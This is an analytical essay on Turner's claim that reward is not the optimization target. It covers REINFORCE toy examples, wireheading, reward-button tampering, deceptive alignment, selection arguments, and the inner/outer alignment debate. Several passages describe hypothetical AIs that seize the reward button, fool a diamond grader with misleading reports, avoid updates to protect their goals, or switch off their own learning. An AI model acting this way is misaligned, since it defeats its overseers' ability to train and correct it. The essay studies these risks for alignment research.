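Both weights start at 0.5. The robot sees trash (activation 1) and does not expect reward (activation 0), so it grabs the trash with probability 0.62. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the trash weight rises by 0.38 and the reward weight stays the same, because the rule changes each weight in proportion to its unit's activation. If the reward unit had had an activation of 0.5, the trash weight would have risen by 0.32 and the reward weight by 0.16.

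So far this supports Turner. But REINFORCE is cruder than the process in the pizza story, because it doesn't identify which thoughts led to the reward. If the robot spins around before grabbing the trash, the update strengthens the spinning too, and it takes many more episodes to separate the useful actions from the useless ones.

The network also has parameters that determine how active each unit is. Activating the reward unit would have made grabbing, the rewarded action, more likely, so an update may push the unit's activation up from 0. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray asked whether ordinary gradient updates wouldn't turn up a parameter that controls how strongly a network aims at reward, if the network has one.

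Turner doubted that a new network would contain such a parameter. He also argued that simpler habits learned earlier would leave little for the parameter to improve. In the example, once the robot grabs the trash 99% of the time, a reward changes either weight by at most 0.01. This limit protects against reward-seeking only on tasks the robot has already mastered. Where the robot still does badly, updates remain large, and a tendency to think about reward could grow if it helped.

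Turner had asked for a detailed story of how an agent might come to optimize reward, and Wei Dai offered one. In Dai's story, the agent receives its reward as an input, notices out of curiosity that the number depends on its behavior, and considers trying to raise it. Training would then favor versions of the agent that decide this is a good idea. Pope objected that updates don't account for rewards the agent hasn't yet received, so training won't reinforce that decision unless the agent first tries it. The objection holds for actions the agent never takes, but less clearly for internal tendencies, because an update that reinforces some other action can also change them.

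The essay originally said that agents which don't think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers", because credit assignment would have no such thoughts to reinforce. In November 2022, Turner replaced this with the weaker statement that the most direct route to reward optimization seems to start from decisions already motivated by reward. He also withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. A randomly initialized network has few useful computations to reinforce, so training must also be able to create new ones.

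### An agent that understands the button

Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, and Turner asks why it would want that. Its past updates strengthened routines for finding and moving trash, and none of those routines is for getting updated.

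This shows that the robot needn't have a motive to press the button, and Turner also argues that it has a motive not to. If the robot wants trash put away, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about the button and neglects trash. Suppose it expects to put away 1,000 pieces over its remaining life, but only 500 if it starts spending half its time on the button. Pressing the button would then be worse by its current goal, because 500 fewer pieces would be put away. Turner thinks most goals give an agent a similar reason to leave the button alone, and that this is also why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who loves dogs, for example, doesn't want to become a person who no longer cares about them.

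The reasoning resembles Dewey's argument about rewriting a utility function, but in Dewey's argument the designers had built the function into the agent. Turner's robot must have acquired a stable goal in training, before it understood the button. It must also care about what happens after the next update and be able to predict that update's effect. Hubinger and colleagues needed nearly the same assumptions for deceptive alignment, but in their 3×3 grid the agent protects its goal by collecting as much reward as it can during training.

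The grid example assumes that a low score erases the agent's goal, while Turner's example assumes that a high reward for a new kind of behavior gradually replaces it. Either can happen in real training, so an agent that wants to keep its goal might seek reward in one situation and avoid it in another.

Turner gave a sharper version in the comments. An agent that has always received a reward of 1 for finding raspberries faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If the agent foresees that the blueberry would change its tastes, it can stay out of the maze, and training will never reinforce going in. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to predict the update should also be able to predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. That holds for an agent that chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but one that judges plans by its current liking for raspberries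 could predict the reward of 100 and still stay out. Turner admitted being unsure when an agent would actually do this.

Filan wrote a similar story about human approval, which Turner edited lightly and endorsed. An AI rewarded for approval first learns to be honest and nice. Later it realizes that tricking people would also earn approval, but it avoids trying it, so training never teaches it to deceive. Filan doubted the story because training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things in case they work, and some of those things would be manipulative. Turner expected the agent to learn to avoid experiments that would change its values for the worse.

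An agent that doesn't want reward might still seize the reward button to protect its values, much as Byrnes expected such an agent to sabotage its learning rule. In a footnote to the essay, Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the person holding the button would lose it either way.

### Why convergence theorems don't settle the question

Some theorems guarantee that a learning process will end with a policy that earns the most reward possible. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly updates each entry:

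new value of a state = the largest available (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. For example, suppose staying at home earns a reward of 1 per step, travelling to the airport and then abroad earns nothing, and taking the drug earns 100 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Round | Home | Airport | Abroad |
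|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 81 | 90 | 100 |

The drug's value spreads backward one state at a time. By the third round it has reached home, where leaving is now worth 81 and staying is worth less. If this guarantee applied to people, Turner argues, their learning algorithm could force them to become addicts. (One commenter pointed out that some people do travel abroad for drugs.)

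This calculation doesn't require anyone to try the drug, because value iteration starts with a complete description of what each action leads to. An agent without that description has to learn by acting, and the corresponding theorems generally require it to try every action in every state repeatedly. Turner observes that a real agent that tried everything even once would soon kill itself. Sensible agents therefore don't explore that way, and nothing guarantees that they will ever try wireheading. He concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

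He is right that there is no guarantee, but an agent can find the button without trying everything, either by accident or because its network generalizes from something similar. An agent that plans with a learned model of the world can also work out, without ever pressing the button, that it would give reward, much as value iteration finds the drug. Whether the agent then presses it depends on how it evaluates its plans, which the theorems don't specify.

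### Selecting for reward and for what comes with it

One objection to Turner is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. He answers that this doesn't follow in general, because evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. This example shows that selection can fail to produce agents that pursue what they were selected for, but not how often it fails.

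Turner's more concrete answer resembles the point Hubinger and colleagues made with red doors. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, selection for reward is equally strong selection for reaching red objects. In general, he says, selection for reward is equally strong selection for its "necessary and sufficient conditions", of which there are probably many. So selection gives reward optimizers no advantage over agents that pursue one of those conditions. Turner goes further than the earlier argument by counting reward itself as one of the candidate goals.

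This works only for things that always accompany reward. Suppose a program checks an AI's answers and wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 correct ones because of their formatting. An AI that only tries to be correct scores at most 95%, while one that works out what the checker accepts can score 100%. Training then favors the second AI, even if neither ever discovers a reward button.

Paul Christiano made this objection in the comments, arguing that limited exploration won't teach an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward unless the reward matches the task perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about what the human will rate highly. Byrnes replied that other pressures, such as penalties on large parameters, can outweigh a slightly higher score. That may be true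 when the differences are small, but the claim of "equally strong selection" is false when the reward differs often and substantially from the task.

### When the tasks vary

Redness coincides with reward in Turner's example because the example has only one kind of task. A system trained to solve mazes, write sonnets and fix programs can't earn reward on every task by pursuing red objects. Suppose it trains on 100 tasks for 100 rewarded episodes each. A routine useful for only one task is strengthened by at most 100 of those rewards, while a general routine that works out what will earn reward and then does it could be strengthened by all 10,000.

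Turner acknowledged in the essay that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking across many tasks while reinforcing each task's own routines only narrowly. He replied that such training also selects "equally hard" for agents that do the rewarded activities. That is correct about final scores, since an agent with 100 separate habits can score as well as one that thinks about reward. But Turner tells researchers to look at how updates build a policy, and reward-based thinking receives many more updates than any single task's routines. His own method therefore supports his conclusion less well than a comparison of scores does.

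*Physics of RL* (2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use, and progress on one task partly carries over to others. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win if it starts out more successful or improves quickly enough to catch up. As the number of tasks grows, it wins more often, even if it was initially rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win, and the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

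The result with varied tasks assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model contains no trained networks that could confirm either assumption. One reader also pointed out that a general skill doesn't have to involve reward, since arithmetic helps with many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

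Like seeking reward, following instructions or satisfying whoever judges the work could earn high reward across many tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also favor several related goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that the main rival predictions, including reward-seeking and almost arbitrary long-term goals, all describe AIs whose behavior reinforcement learning would favor. Varied training thus weakens the case for narrow goals such as redness without showing that the policy's goal will be reward.

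### Pressing the button early

Turner also considers what happens if the AI presses the button while exploring, before it has formed other goals. Credit assignment would then make the AI more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict the effects of pressing it, and compares this to parents keeping cocaine out of the crib.

This is a large concession. Suppose a robot usually puts trash away for a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance per episode of pressing a button for a reward of 10. With REINFORCE and a learning rate of 0.1, one press raises the chance of another to about 7%, a second raises it to 32% and a third to 65%, ignoring the small updates from trash in between. The robot will probably press the button at least once in its first hundred episodes. If the initial chance were one in a billion, it would almost certainly never press it.

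*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (Geodesic, 2026) illustrates the same "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which what a model ends up learning can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first. By Turner's own account, then, a system trained with an easily reachable button could become a reward optimizer. His prediction depends on the system learning the task before it can reach the button.

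Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment on reward tampering in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. An agent in a grid has a simple task near its starting point, and buttons elsewhere in the grid determine its reward. An automatic system sets the button pattern to match success at the task 99% of the time and sets it at random otherwise. Steiner expected an ordinary gradient-trained agent to learn the task and ignore the buttons if flipping them at random usually led to a bad reward. If random flips did little harm, he expected a sizeable share of agents to tamper with them. He thought agents with a learned world model, or ones built to explore, would tamper more often.

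Turner said these sounded like predictions he would make too. He and Steiner still disagreed about an agent that is good at exploring and discovers a distant button late in training. Steiner thought the agent would go and press the button once it worked out how, and Turner thought it wouldn't want to. No results for the experiment appear in the thread.

### Reward as a reinforcement schedule

Turner's other main claim is that reward is better seen as a reinforcement schedule than as a utility function. On this view, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing, seeking and putting away trash. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner thinks most practitioners instead see reward as a ranking of outcomes, for example by how good it is to have all the trash put away.

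In the two-action example, rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B rank the actions the same way as rewards of 0 for A and −1 for B, so the two pairs are interchangeable as utilities. They can still produce different updates in plain REINFORCE. If a policy starts at even odds and takes A first, its probability of A rises to 0.73 under the first pair and stays at 0.50 under the second. If it takes B first, that probability stays at 0.50 under the first pair and rises to 0.73 under the second. The average update is the same under both pairs, and subtracting a suitable baseline removes the difference between individual updates.

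The timing of reward also affects which actions it strengthens. One engineer might reward a robot each time a piece of trash lands in the can, and another might give the same total reward at the end of the day. Both schemes rank whole days identically, but the second also strengthens whatever the robot did after it put away the last piece, because each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it.

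These examples support Turner's view that a ranking of outcomes leaves out part of what a reward does, but a reward may still express such a ranking. An engineer who gives 10 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one may well be recording which outcome is better, and training then uses the same numbers to update the policy. Since training moves the policy toward higher expected reward on average, treating reward as a utility is a reasonable way to predict the direction of training, though it is a poor guide to the trained policy's goal.

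Turner says this claim should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates, and that a similar lesson applies to other training signals. The claim doesn't extend to AIXI, which he accepts would wirehead, but he knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI in the limit.

### The advice

Turner concludes that researchers should distrust any argument that assumes agents will optimize reward until someone supports that assumption separately. They should also treat wireheading as unlikely in trained agents unless they can explain why training would make thoughts about getting reward a main motive. And they should stop looking for an "outer objective" that would be safe to maximize, because training probably won't produce an agent that maximizes it. Turner thinks the only remaining question is how to grow good cognition inside the trained agent.

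Turner still finds selection arguments useful for thinking of possible failures, such as an agent that presses the reward button. But he wants researchers to check each possibility by asking which training updates would produce it.

The advice about outer objectives depends on the prediction that agents won't optimize reward, not just on the interpretation of reward. If training sometimes does produce reward optimizers, it matters a great deal whether the reward is safe to maximize. Even if it never does, what gets rewarded still matters because, as Ngo noted in the comments, rewarding agents for lying tends to make them less honest. Turner also admitted he had little idea how to improve a reward function to produce better cognition, since he didn't know which rewards lead to which thoughts.

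### Concessions and later limits

Turner expected generally intelligent trained agents to have some values concerning reward, but secondary ones, weaker than their main values and formed after them. He thought that some people care about reward for its own sake, and considered this the best remaining evidence that an AI might too. He also acknowledged that describing gradient updates in English is risky, because changes to a network's parameters may not correspond to anything like "be more likely to eat pizza".

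Turner wrote in the 2022 essay that the choice of learning algorithm might affect the prediction, but that the essay's key lessons probably applied generally. In September 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly without building a separate model of the world for planning. On his website, he writes that he still expects to draw similar conclusions about agents that do use such a model. He suggests that the key factor may be how much of the agent's computation comes from search while it is running.

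This limit applies only to the learning rule, not to the policies it can produce. A policy-gradient method can produce a network like RL², which keeps adapting to reward after training, and might in principle also produce a policy that plans to obtain reward. So the essay's stated scope doesn't rule out a reward optimizer.

The most consequential gap concerns language models, which developers pretrain to predict huge amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. In the 2022 essay, Turner wrote only that pretraining changes an agent's initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyze. The pretraining text includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it. A language model can therefore represent reward internally from the first reinforcement learning update, like the robot whose reward unit was already half active.

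The essay dismissed the idea that a system might think about reward early on by asking why a robot in a blue room wouldn't be just as likely to think about making the wall blue. In the 2025 review, Turner says he hadn't understood how pretraining makes such early thoughts about reward possible, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". He also withdraws the argument that reward-seeking would have to begin early, before a system knows what reward is.

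In the review, Turner gives two more reasons to consider reward optimization likelier than he did in 2022. Models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs always chase reward, and then act that way. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning, without such instructions or demonstrations, won't turn a system into a reward optimizer.

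## 2022 and after: the dispute over what was new

Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, who cowrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", and Richard Ngo, who wrote "AGI safety from first principles", replied in the comments under Turner's essay. All three had already written about reward and learned goals. They accepted that a policy trained on reward need not have reward as its goal, but doubted that this was new. Ngo also doubted the advice Turner drew from it.

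### Was it all in the 2019 paper?

In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, van Merwijk wrote that the essay's basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in the 2019 paper, and asked Turner what was different.

Turner answered that the improbability of wireheading was only half of the essay, and that the other half was his claim that reward is not a kind of utility function. He thought the 2019 paper obscured this by calling the reward function an "objective". He allowed that its authors might have understood this privately, but when he skimmed the paper he couldn't find the point, even though he knew what to look for.

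Van Merwijk replied that they had understood very explicitly that training reinforces a network's existing computations. This idea was "completely core to our story of deception", van Merwijk said, and nobody could make sense of that story without it. Van Merwijk added that describing the base optimizer as "trying" to achieve an objective and "failing" was only a metaphor. Van Merwijk did not claim that the paper had communicated this well.

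The paper's text supports van Merwijk only in part. In its 3×3 grid, the agent waits because an update would otherwise replace its goal, so the example depends on updates that act on an existing system. But that update installs the base objective all at once rather than strengthening the thoughts behind a rewarded action, as the update in Turner's pizza story does. Deception also makes sense without any updates. In the analogy Hubinger used on the AXRP podcast, Pascal follows the Bible because he knows that a god selects people for it, and nobody edits Pascal's mind. A reader could follow the whole argument about deception without picturing a reward strengthening particular computations.

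Turner complained that people told him his point was obvious and then kept making the mistake. Van Merwijk attributed this to a cycle in which a reader doesn't understand an explanation, later works out the idea alone, writes a new explanation, and concludes that the old one never contained the idea. The next reader then does the same. If people still made the mistake after talking to Turner, van Merwijk argued, Turner's explanation hadn't conveyed the idea either. Van Merwijk had also spent years telling people not to expect wireheading from trained agents unless the training environment offers the option, and had thought that anyone who read the 2019 paper would see why.

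The experience of Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, fits this account. Järviniemi had first met the idea in "Risks from Learned Optimization" and could repeat terms such as "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" without really understanding them. Some months later Järviniemi read the essay, "and then it clicked". Järviniemi wrote that part of the essay's value was that readers didn't have to juggle four new terms built from "base", "mesa", "optimizer" and "objective". Earlier exposure to the paper may be part of why Järviniemi understood the essay, so the case doesn't show that the essay would work better for a newcomer.

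### How many researchers already knew

Hubinger objected to a different claim, that few people had absorbed the point. He wrote that the 2019 paper is "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that optimizes a specified reward function. He thought the field had been working with this idea ever since and that most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction by 2022. He liked the essay and was glad to have another explanation of the idea.

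Turner's evidence to the contrary came from private conversations. One senior researcher, asked what a specific training setup would produce, had made the mistake and acknowledged it. Another had made the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with Turner. Turner said he had such conversations every week, and that Hubinger and Rohin Shah were the two people he would most have expected to understand already. Another commenter, who also often had to explain the point, offered an explanation consistent with both sides: people understood the point when someone raised it but didn't apply it in the rest of their reasoning about alignment. Neither Turner nor Hubinger had anything like a survey, so it remains unknown how common the mistake was.

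Ngo thought Turner had overestimated how new his essay's point was, and quoted his own 2020 passage about samples from an objective function shaping an agent's motivations. He said the essay strongly reminded him of how he had changed his mind before writing that passage, but that Turner had stated the point "far too strongly".

They tested this on *Reward is Enough*, a paper by Richard Sutton and other well-known researchers. Turner had cited it as proof that the field of reinforcement learning didn't understand the issue, and said he had found no published rebuttal in 15 minutes of searching. Ngo quoted the paper's summary, which proposes that maximizing reward is enough to drive intelligent behavior, and pointed out that this can be true whether or not the resulting policy pursues reward. He compared Turner to someone who learns that humans don't optimize for genetic fitness and concludes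 that evolutionary biologists are wrong to say that evolution does. Turner reread the paper, admitted he had misunderstood part of it and provisionally retracted the comment, though he still thought the paper missed the key points.

Ngo also pointed out an exaggeration in the essay, which originally said that reward does not "magically" spawn thoughts about reward. Ngo wrote that a sufficiently intelligent policy will have the concept of reward anyway, because it will know many facts about machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed and changed "magically" to "automatically".

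### Seven claims in four texts

The table shows how close each text came to stating the claim. "Implied" means the claim follows from something in the text but isn't stated there.

| Claim | Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | Mikulik (2019) | Ngo (2020) | Turner (July 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy's goal may differ from its reward | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| The policy doesn't consult the reward when it acts | stated | stated | implied | implied |
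| Reward shapes the policy's motivation | implied | stated | stated | stated |
| Reward-seeking is not the default | implied | stated | implied | stated |
| Reward is not a utility function | absent | implied | implied | stated |
| The point holds without internal search | absent | stated | implied | stated |
| Matching the learned goal to the reward should not be the aim | absent | stated | implied | stated |

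Van Merwijk's claim holds for the first four rows of the table, which the 2019 paper covers in some form. The paper states the second row more plainly than Turner did, but it has no counterpart to the last three. It applies the term "mesa-objective" only to systems that search, and it counts a mesa-objective equal to the base objective as success.

Mikulik's column is the fullest of those from before 2022. A footnote in Turner's essay credits "Utility ≠ Reward" with the point that an agent optimized by reward does not necessarily optimize for reward. In a later comment, Turner said he had reread it and was "pleasantly surprised" by its treatment and its hedges. He took this as evidence that at least some people had understood his points earlier. Mikulik's entry in the last row rests on a single paragraph about end-to-end alignment, which presents the idea as an option, while Turner presents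 it as advice.

The claims in the row on reward-seeking differ in strength. Mikulik predicted that a policy's goal would differ from the reward it was trained on. That prediction allows for a policy whose goal is some other version of reward, such as a high number on its own display. Turner says in a footnote that his essay goes further on this point. He expected that trained agents probably wouldn't strongly optimize any reward signal. Ngo's entry in this row is the weakest in the table, since he warned only against seeing agents "solely" as reward-maximizers.

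In the table, only Turner's column has "stated" for the claim that reward is not a utility function, but Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is not in the table, had made nearly the same point. A commenter quoted the passage, which comes from a section headed "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler wrote there that rewards are "signals that guide training" and that the trained agents don't get their values from them. He added that researchers in practice vary and select among training systems, and that these systems, the developers and the trained agents all have different purposes. The passage is brief and doesn't explain how the signals guide training.

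### Turner's charge that the paper argues from selection

The table has no row for how each text argues, which Turner cared about at least as much as the conclusions. As he remembered the 2019 paper from a skim, most of its arguments were about which systems training selects for. He asked van Merwijk for examples of other people spelling out which computations a reward reinforces.

The charge is fair as a rough count. Of the paper's four reasons to expect a wrong objective, only one, subprocess interdependence, depends on how updates change the existing network. According to that argument, gradient descent first builds the ability to pursue a proxy, because that ability is the only addition that helps right away.

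Hubinger and colleagues reason similarly in an earlier passage on whether training can produce a mesa-optimizer at all. They write that even if the finished mesa-optimizer would score well, training has to be able to reach it by a path along which performance improves at almost every step. If a search procedure is useless until much of it is in place, gradient descent may never assemble one. This is close to Turner's complaint about people who jump from "high reward" to "therefore training finds it".

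Subprocess interdependence also leads to a prediction much like Turner's. He expected an agent to start optimizing for "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward" before it could become a reward optimizer. In both predictions, the agent first optimizes for something correlated with reward, because that goal is easier to build from what is already there.

The 2019 paper treats abilities as units that training adds when they are useful. It does not trace how a single reward changes the parameters depending on what was active at the time. Turner attempts this in his pizza story, but for thoughts in a brain rather than weights in a network.

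### Two features and one reward

An invented example shows what the extra detail can add. A policy chooses between two objects in a maze by giving each a score:

score = door weight × door feature + red weight × red feature

The softmax formula turns the two scores into probabilities. In training, the target is always a red door, with a door feature of 1 and a red feature of 2 because the policy's camera registers color more strongly than shape. The alternative is a grey box, with 0 for both features. Choosing the target earns a reward of 1 and choosing the box earns 0.

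Both weights start at 0, so the policy picks the target half the time. With REINFORCE and a learning rate of 1, each rewarded choice changes the weights by

(1 − probability of the target) × (1, 2)

The first success adds 0.5 to the door weight and 1 to the red weight. Every later success also adds twice as much to the red weight as to the door weight, because the red feature is twice as large. After a little under 30 successes, the weights are about 1 and 2. The target's score is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the policy picks it 99.3% of the time.

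Now the policy chooses between a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. The door scores 1 and the object scores 4, so the policy picks the object about 95% of the time.

Many other weights would have done equally well in training:

| Door weight, red weight | Picks the target in training | Later picks the red object over a blue door |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 3, 1 | 99.3% | 27% |
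| 1, 2 | 99.3% | 95% |
| 0, 2.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

All four policies earn the same training reward, so selection on that reward can't distinguish between these rows. But the update, starting from zero, can only move the weights along the line where the red weight is twice the door weight, so it ends at the third row.

A defender of selection arguments can reasonably reply that selection need not depend on reward alone. Hubinger and colleagues list penalties on large parameters among the influences on what training finds. Of all the weights that give the target a score of 5, the pair 1 and 2 has the smallest sum of squares, so a selection argument that adds a preference for small weights gives the same answer as the update.

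The two methods give different predictions when the policy's weights don't start at zero. Suppose earlier training has given it a door weight of 3. The same updates then reach a target score of 5 at weights of 3.4 and 0.8, and the policy picks the red object only 14% of the time. The preference for small weights would still predict 95%. Preferring weights close to the starting point could fix this, but only someone who had thought about the updates would know to do that.

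### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano also disagreed with Turner about what counts as an explanation. He wrote that if one model gets a lower training loss than another, that is already a strong and "mechanistic" reason to expect gradient descent to learn it. He argued that in a system that understands the world well, choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so he expected training to select for it over time.

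Turner replied that this explains why an event should happen but not the causal chain that makes it happen. Christiano offered GPT-3 as a counterexample to the demand for such a chain, because it learned to use the meanings of words as well as statistical associations between them. He suggested that, by Turner's reasoning, one should wonder how gradient descent could ever find this if the network wasn't already using meanings. Turner thought the cases differed because a language model learns from the correct next word, which gives an exact direction for improvement, while a reinforcement learner only gets feedback on what it tries.

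The maze policy can illustrate both positions. Suppose its engineers notice the problem when the weights are 1 and 2. From then on, they train it only on choices between a blue door, which earns a reward of 1, and a red object, which earns 0. The door is now the better choice, as in Christiano's argument. But the policy picks the door only about once in 21 tries, and it gets no reward and no update until it does. After the first success, the weights are about 1.95 and 0.10, and the policy picks the door 85% of the time.

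So with enough training, the policy ends up choosing the higher reward, as Christiano's rule predicts. The answer to Turner's question about the chain determines how long this takes. If the policy picks the blue door once in a billion tries, it would take longer than any real training run. An imperfect reward is more favorable to Christiano, because the policy constantly runs into small mismatches between reward and task without having to look for them.

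Steven Byrnes sided with Turner on several points in the thread, but said he would have limited the essay to a specific class of algorithms and softened "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". Christiano's objection is strong against the original wording but barely applies to Byrnes's version.

### Does it matter whether reward is called an objective?

Van Merwijk put the question about wording to Turner directly. Compare these two positions:

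- The reward function is an objective, but it affects behavior only by reinforcing computations in the network, and it doesn't encode the network's goal.
- The reward function is not an objective. It affects behavior only by reinforcing computations in the network, and it doesn't encode the network's goal.

Van Merwijk couldn't see what describing reward as a criterion for reinforcing computations, rather than as an "objective", added about how the learner works. Turner compared calling reward an "objective" to calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk answered that "objective" has no definition strict enough to make the word false, and that a criterion for reinforcing computations met the coauthors' own definition.

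Van Merwijk is right as far as predictions about networks go. Someone who calls the maze reward an objective will compute the same weights, 1 and 2, and expect the same 95% as someone who calls it a "cognition-updater", because the calculation doesn't depend on the name.

The level of detail does change predictions, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse. Turner reports a comparison by Rohin Shah, in which the view that training optimizes a network for high reward is the "Newtonian mechanics" of deep learning, and the view that each reward makes a particular change to the network is its "quantum mechanics", more accurate but harder to use. Physicists use Newton's laws for most purposes and know where they fail. Turner complained that alignment researchers didn't treat the simpler view as a shortcut. When he described the detailed one, they took it for a theory peculiar to him and his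 collaborators.

The word "objective" could still lead researchers to ask whether something would be safe to maximize before they ask what it does to a network. Van Merwijk conceded that the word may in practice fail to convey the mechanism to readers. The evidence for this consists of anecdotes like Järviniemi's and Turner's.

Hubinger defended the word on other grounds. Designers often write a reward function as an objective, and anyone who had AIXI could build a reward maximizer directly from it. Turner replied that nobody would reach general intelligence that way. Ngo preferred to keep the word and specify whose target it refers to. The learning algorithm has an optimization target and the trained policy may have another, so he avoided speaking of "the agent's" target and disliked Turner's title for implying that there is only one. Ngo's rule is easy to follow and would have prevented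 much of the argument, including the quarrel over *Reward is Enough*.

### December 2022: the case against inner and outer alignment

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner advised researchers to stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximize. He later wrote that he had hoped readers would conclude that inner and outer alignment were the wrong way to divide the problem. That hope "proved wildly optimistic", so in December 2022 he argued the point at length in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.

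The essay criticizes a plan in which engineers write a grading procedure that captures what they want, then train an AI to care only about its grade. Turner's main example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the engineers succeed completely in making the AI care only about that estimate. The AI then doesn't care about diamonds, so if some plan would fool the grader into an enormous estimate, the AI prefers it to any plan that makes real diamonds.

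| Plan | Real diamonds | Grader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run a diamond press | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Show the grader a misleading report | 0 | 1,000,000 |

With these invented numbers, an AI that values diamonds runs the press, and an AI that values the estimate writes the report. Turner was 95% confident that any such grader would have inputs of this kind, because the space of plans is enormous and the AI searching it would be superintelligent. The engineers would then have built a system in which one part tries to trick another. He quotes a comparison with a toaster that has a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

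The alternative is to use whatever rewards get the AI to care about diamonds. Turner compares rewards to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Mikulik had already described rewards as levers, and Turner argues for the same view at much greater length.

Turner cites human beings as evidence that this can work. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing the signals from his brain's reward circuitry, although those signals helped form his loyalty. In the terms used in 2019, his values are an inner alignment failure. Quintin Pope, whom the essay quotes, concluded that such failures are the only process known to have produced human values, and that researchers who try to prevent them are ruling out the only method with a record of success.

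This comparison suits reinforcement learning better than the one with evolution, because it concerns learning within a single brain. It is still weak evidence about AI, because the same process also produces cruel people and a brain differs from an artificial network in many ways. Turner himself put it at "around a bit or so" of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had considered the two approaches equally promising would move to about 67% against 33%.

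### Where the critics and the criticized agree

Parts of the plan under attack had few defenders. After reading a draft, Christiano told Turner that the reward needn't match what people want exactly, only closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ in situations it can reach. This is a weaker requirement than a grader that no plan could fool, but it is still demanding if the AI is cleverer than the people who grade it.

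Hubinger had already criticized his own terms. The essay quotes his remark that "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was to assume that engineers should start from an aligned loss function and aim for a model that optimizes it. He had since proposed "training stories" instead, in which engineers describe the model they hope to get and explain why their training would produce that model rather than another. Turner liked this framework.

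An appendix to the December essay narrows the gap further by reporting a looser definition of the goal, which Hubinger gave Turner in private. If the reward function rewards gold coins, the aim is an AI that cares about gold coins. Turner wrote a dialogue to check that he had understood, and Hubinger called it "a pretty reasonable representation". In it, a person watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it solves a maze and touches the gold coin at the end. The AI could fool this person by putting a fake display in the window. On the looser definition that isn't a flaw in the goal, because the AI only needs to come to care about gold coins, not button presses.

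Turner disagreed with this much less. The Hubinger in the dialogue still expects engineers to need better rewards in practice, for example to stop the AI from learning to value silver coins too. So if "matching the reward" means adopting the goal the designers had in mind, the two differ mainly over how hard the reward must be to game. The last row of the table shows a contradiction between the 2019 paper and Turner only if "the reward" means the output of the grading procedure.

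### Better rewards or better theories of training

In the December essay, Turner accepts that, other things being equal, engineers should reward an AI for good actions and penalize it for bad ones. For chess he would simply reward winning, because the rules settle exactly what counts as a win. But he objects to the idea that a reward must stay correct for everything a superintelligent AI might do. He argues that the reward hardly matters by then, because an AI that capable could set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change, or set the reward itself if it did. He would focus on the early and middle parts of training, when values form and people can still supervise.

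That advice depends on good values forming early. If they don't, an AI that switches off its own updates keeps the bad ones.

The effect a reward has on a network can also be a reason not to use it, even when the reward looks right. In one of Turner's examples, engineers have an AI that already cares about people, and they want to make sure it never leaves the lab without permission. They generate situations in which it would leave, including one where it believes that someone outside is dying and that asking would take too long. The AI goes to help, and they penalize it. The penalty correctly expresses what they want, but the resulting update may weaken the AI's concern for people in danger. Whether this would happen in a real network is an open question, but an engineer who asks only whether the reward expresses the rule will not think to check.

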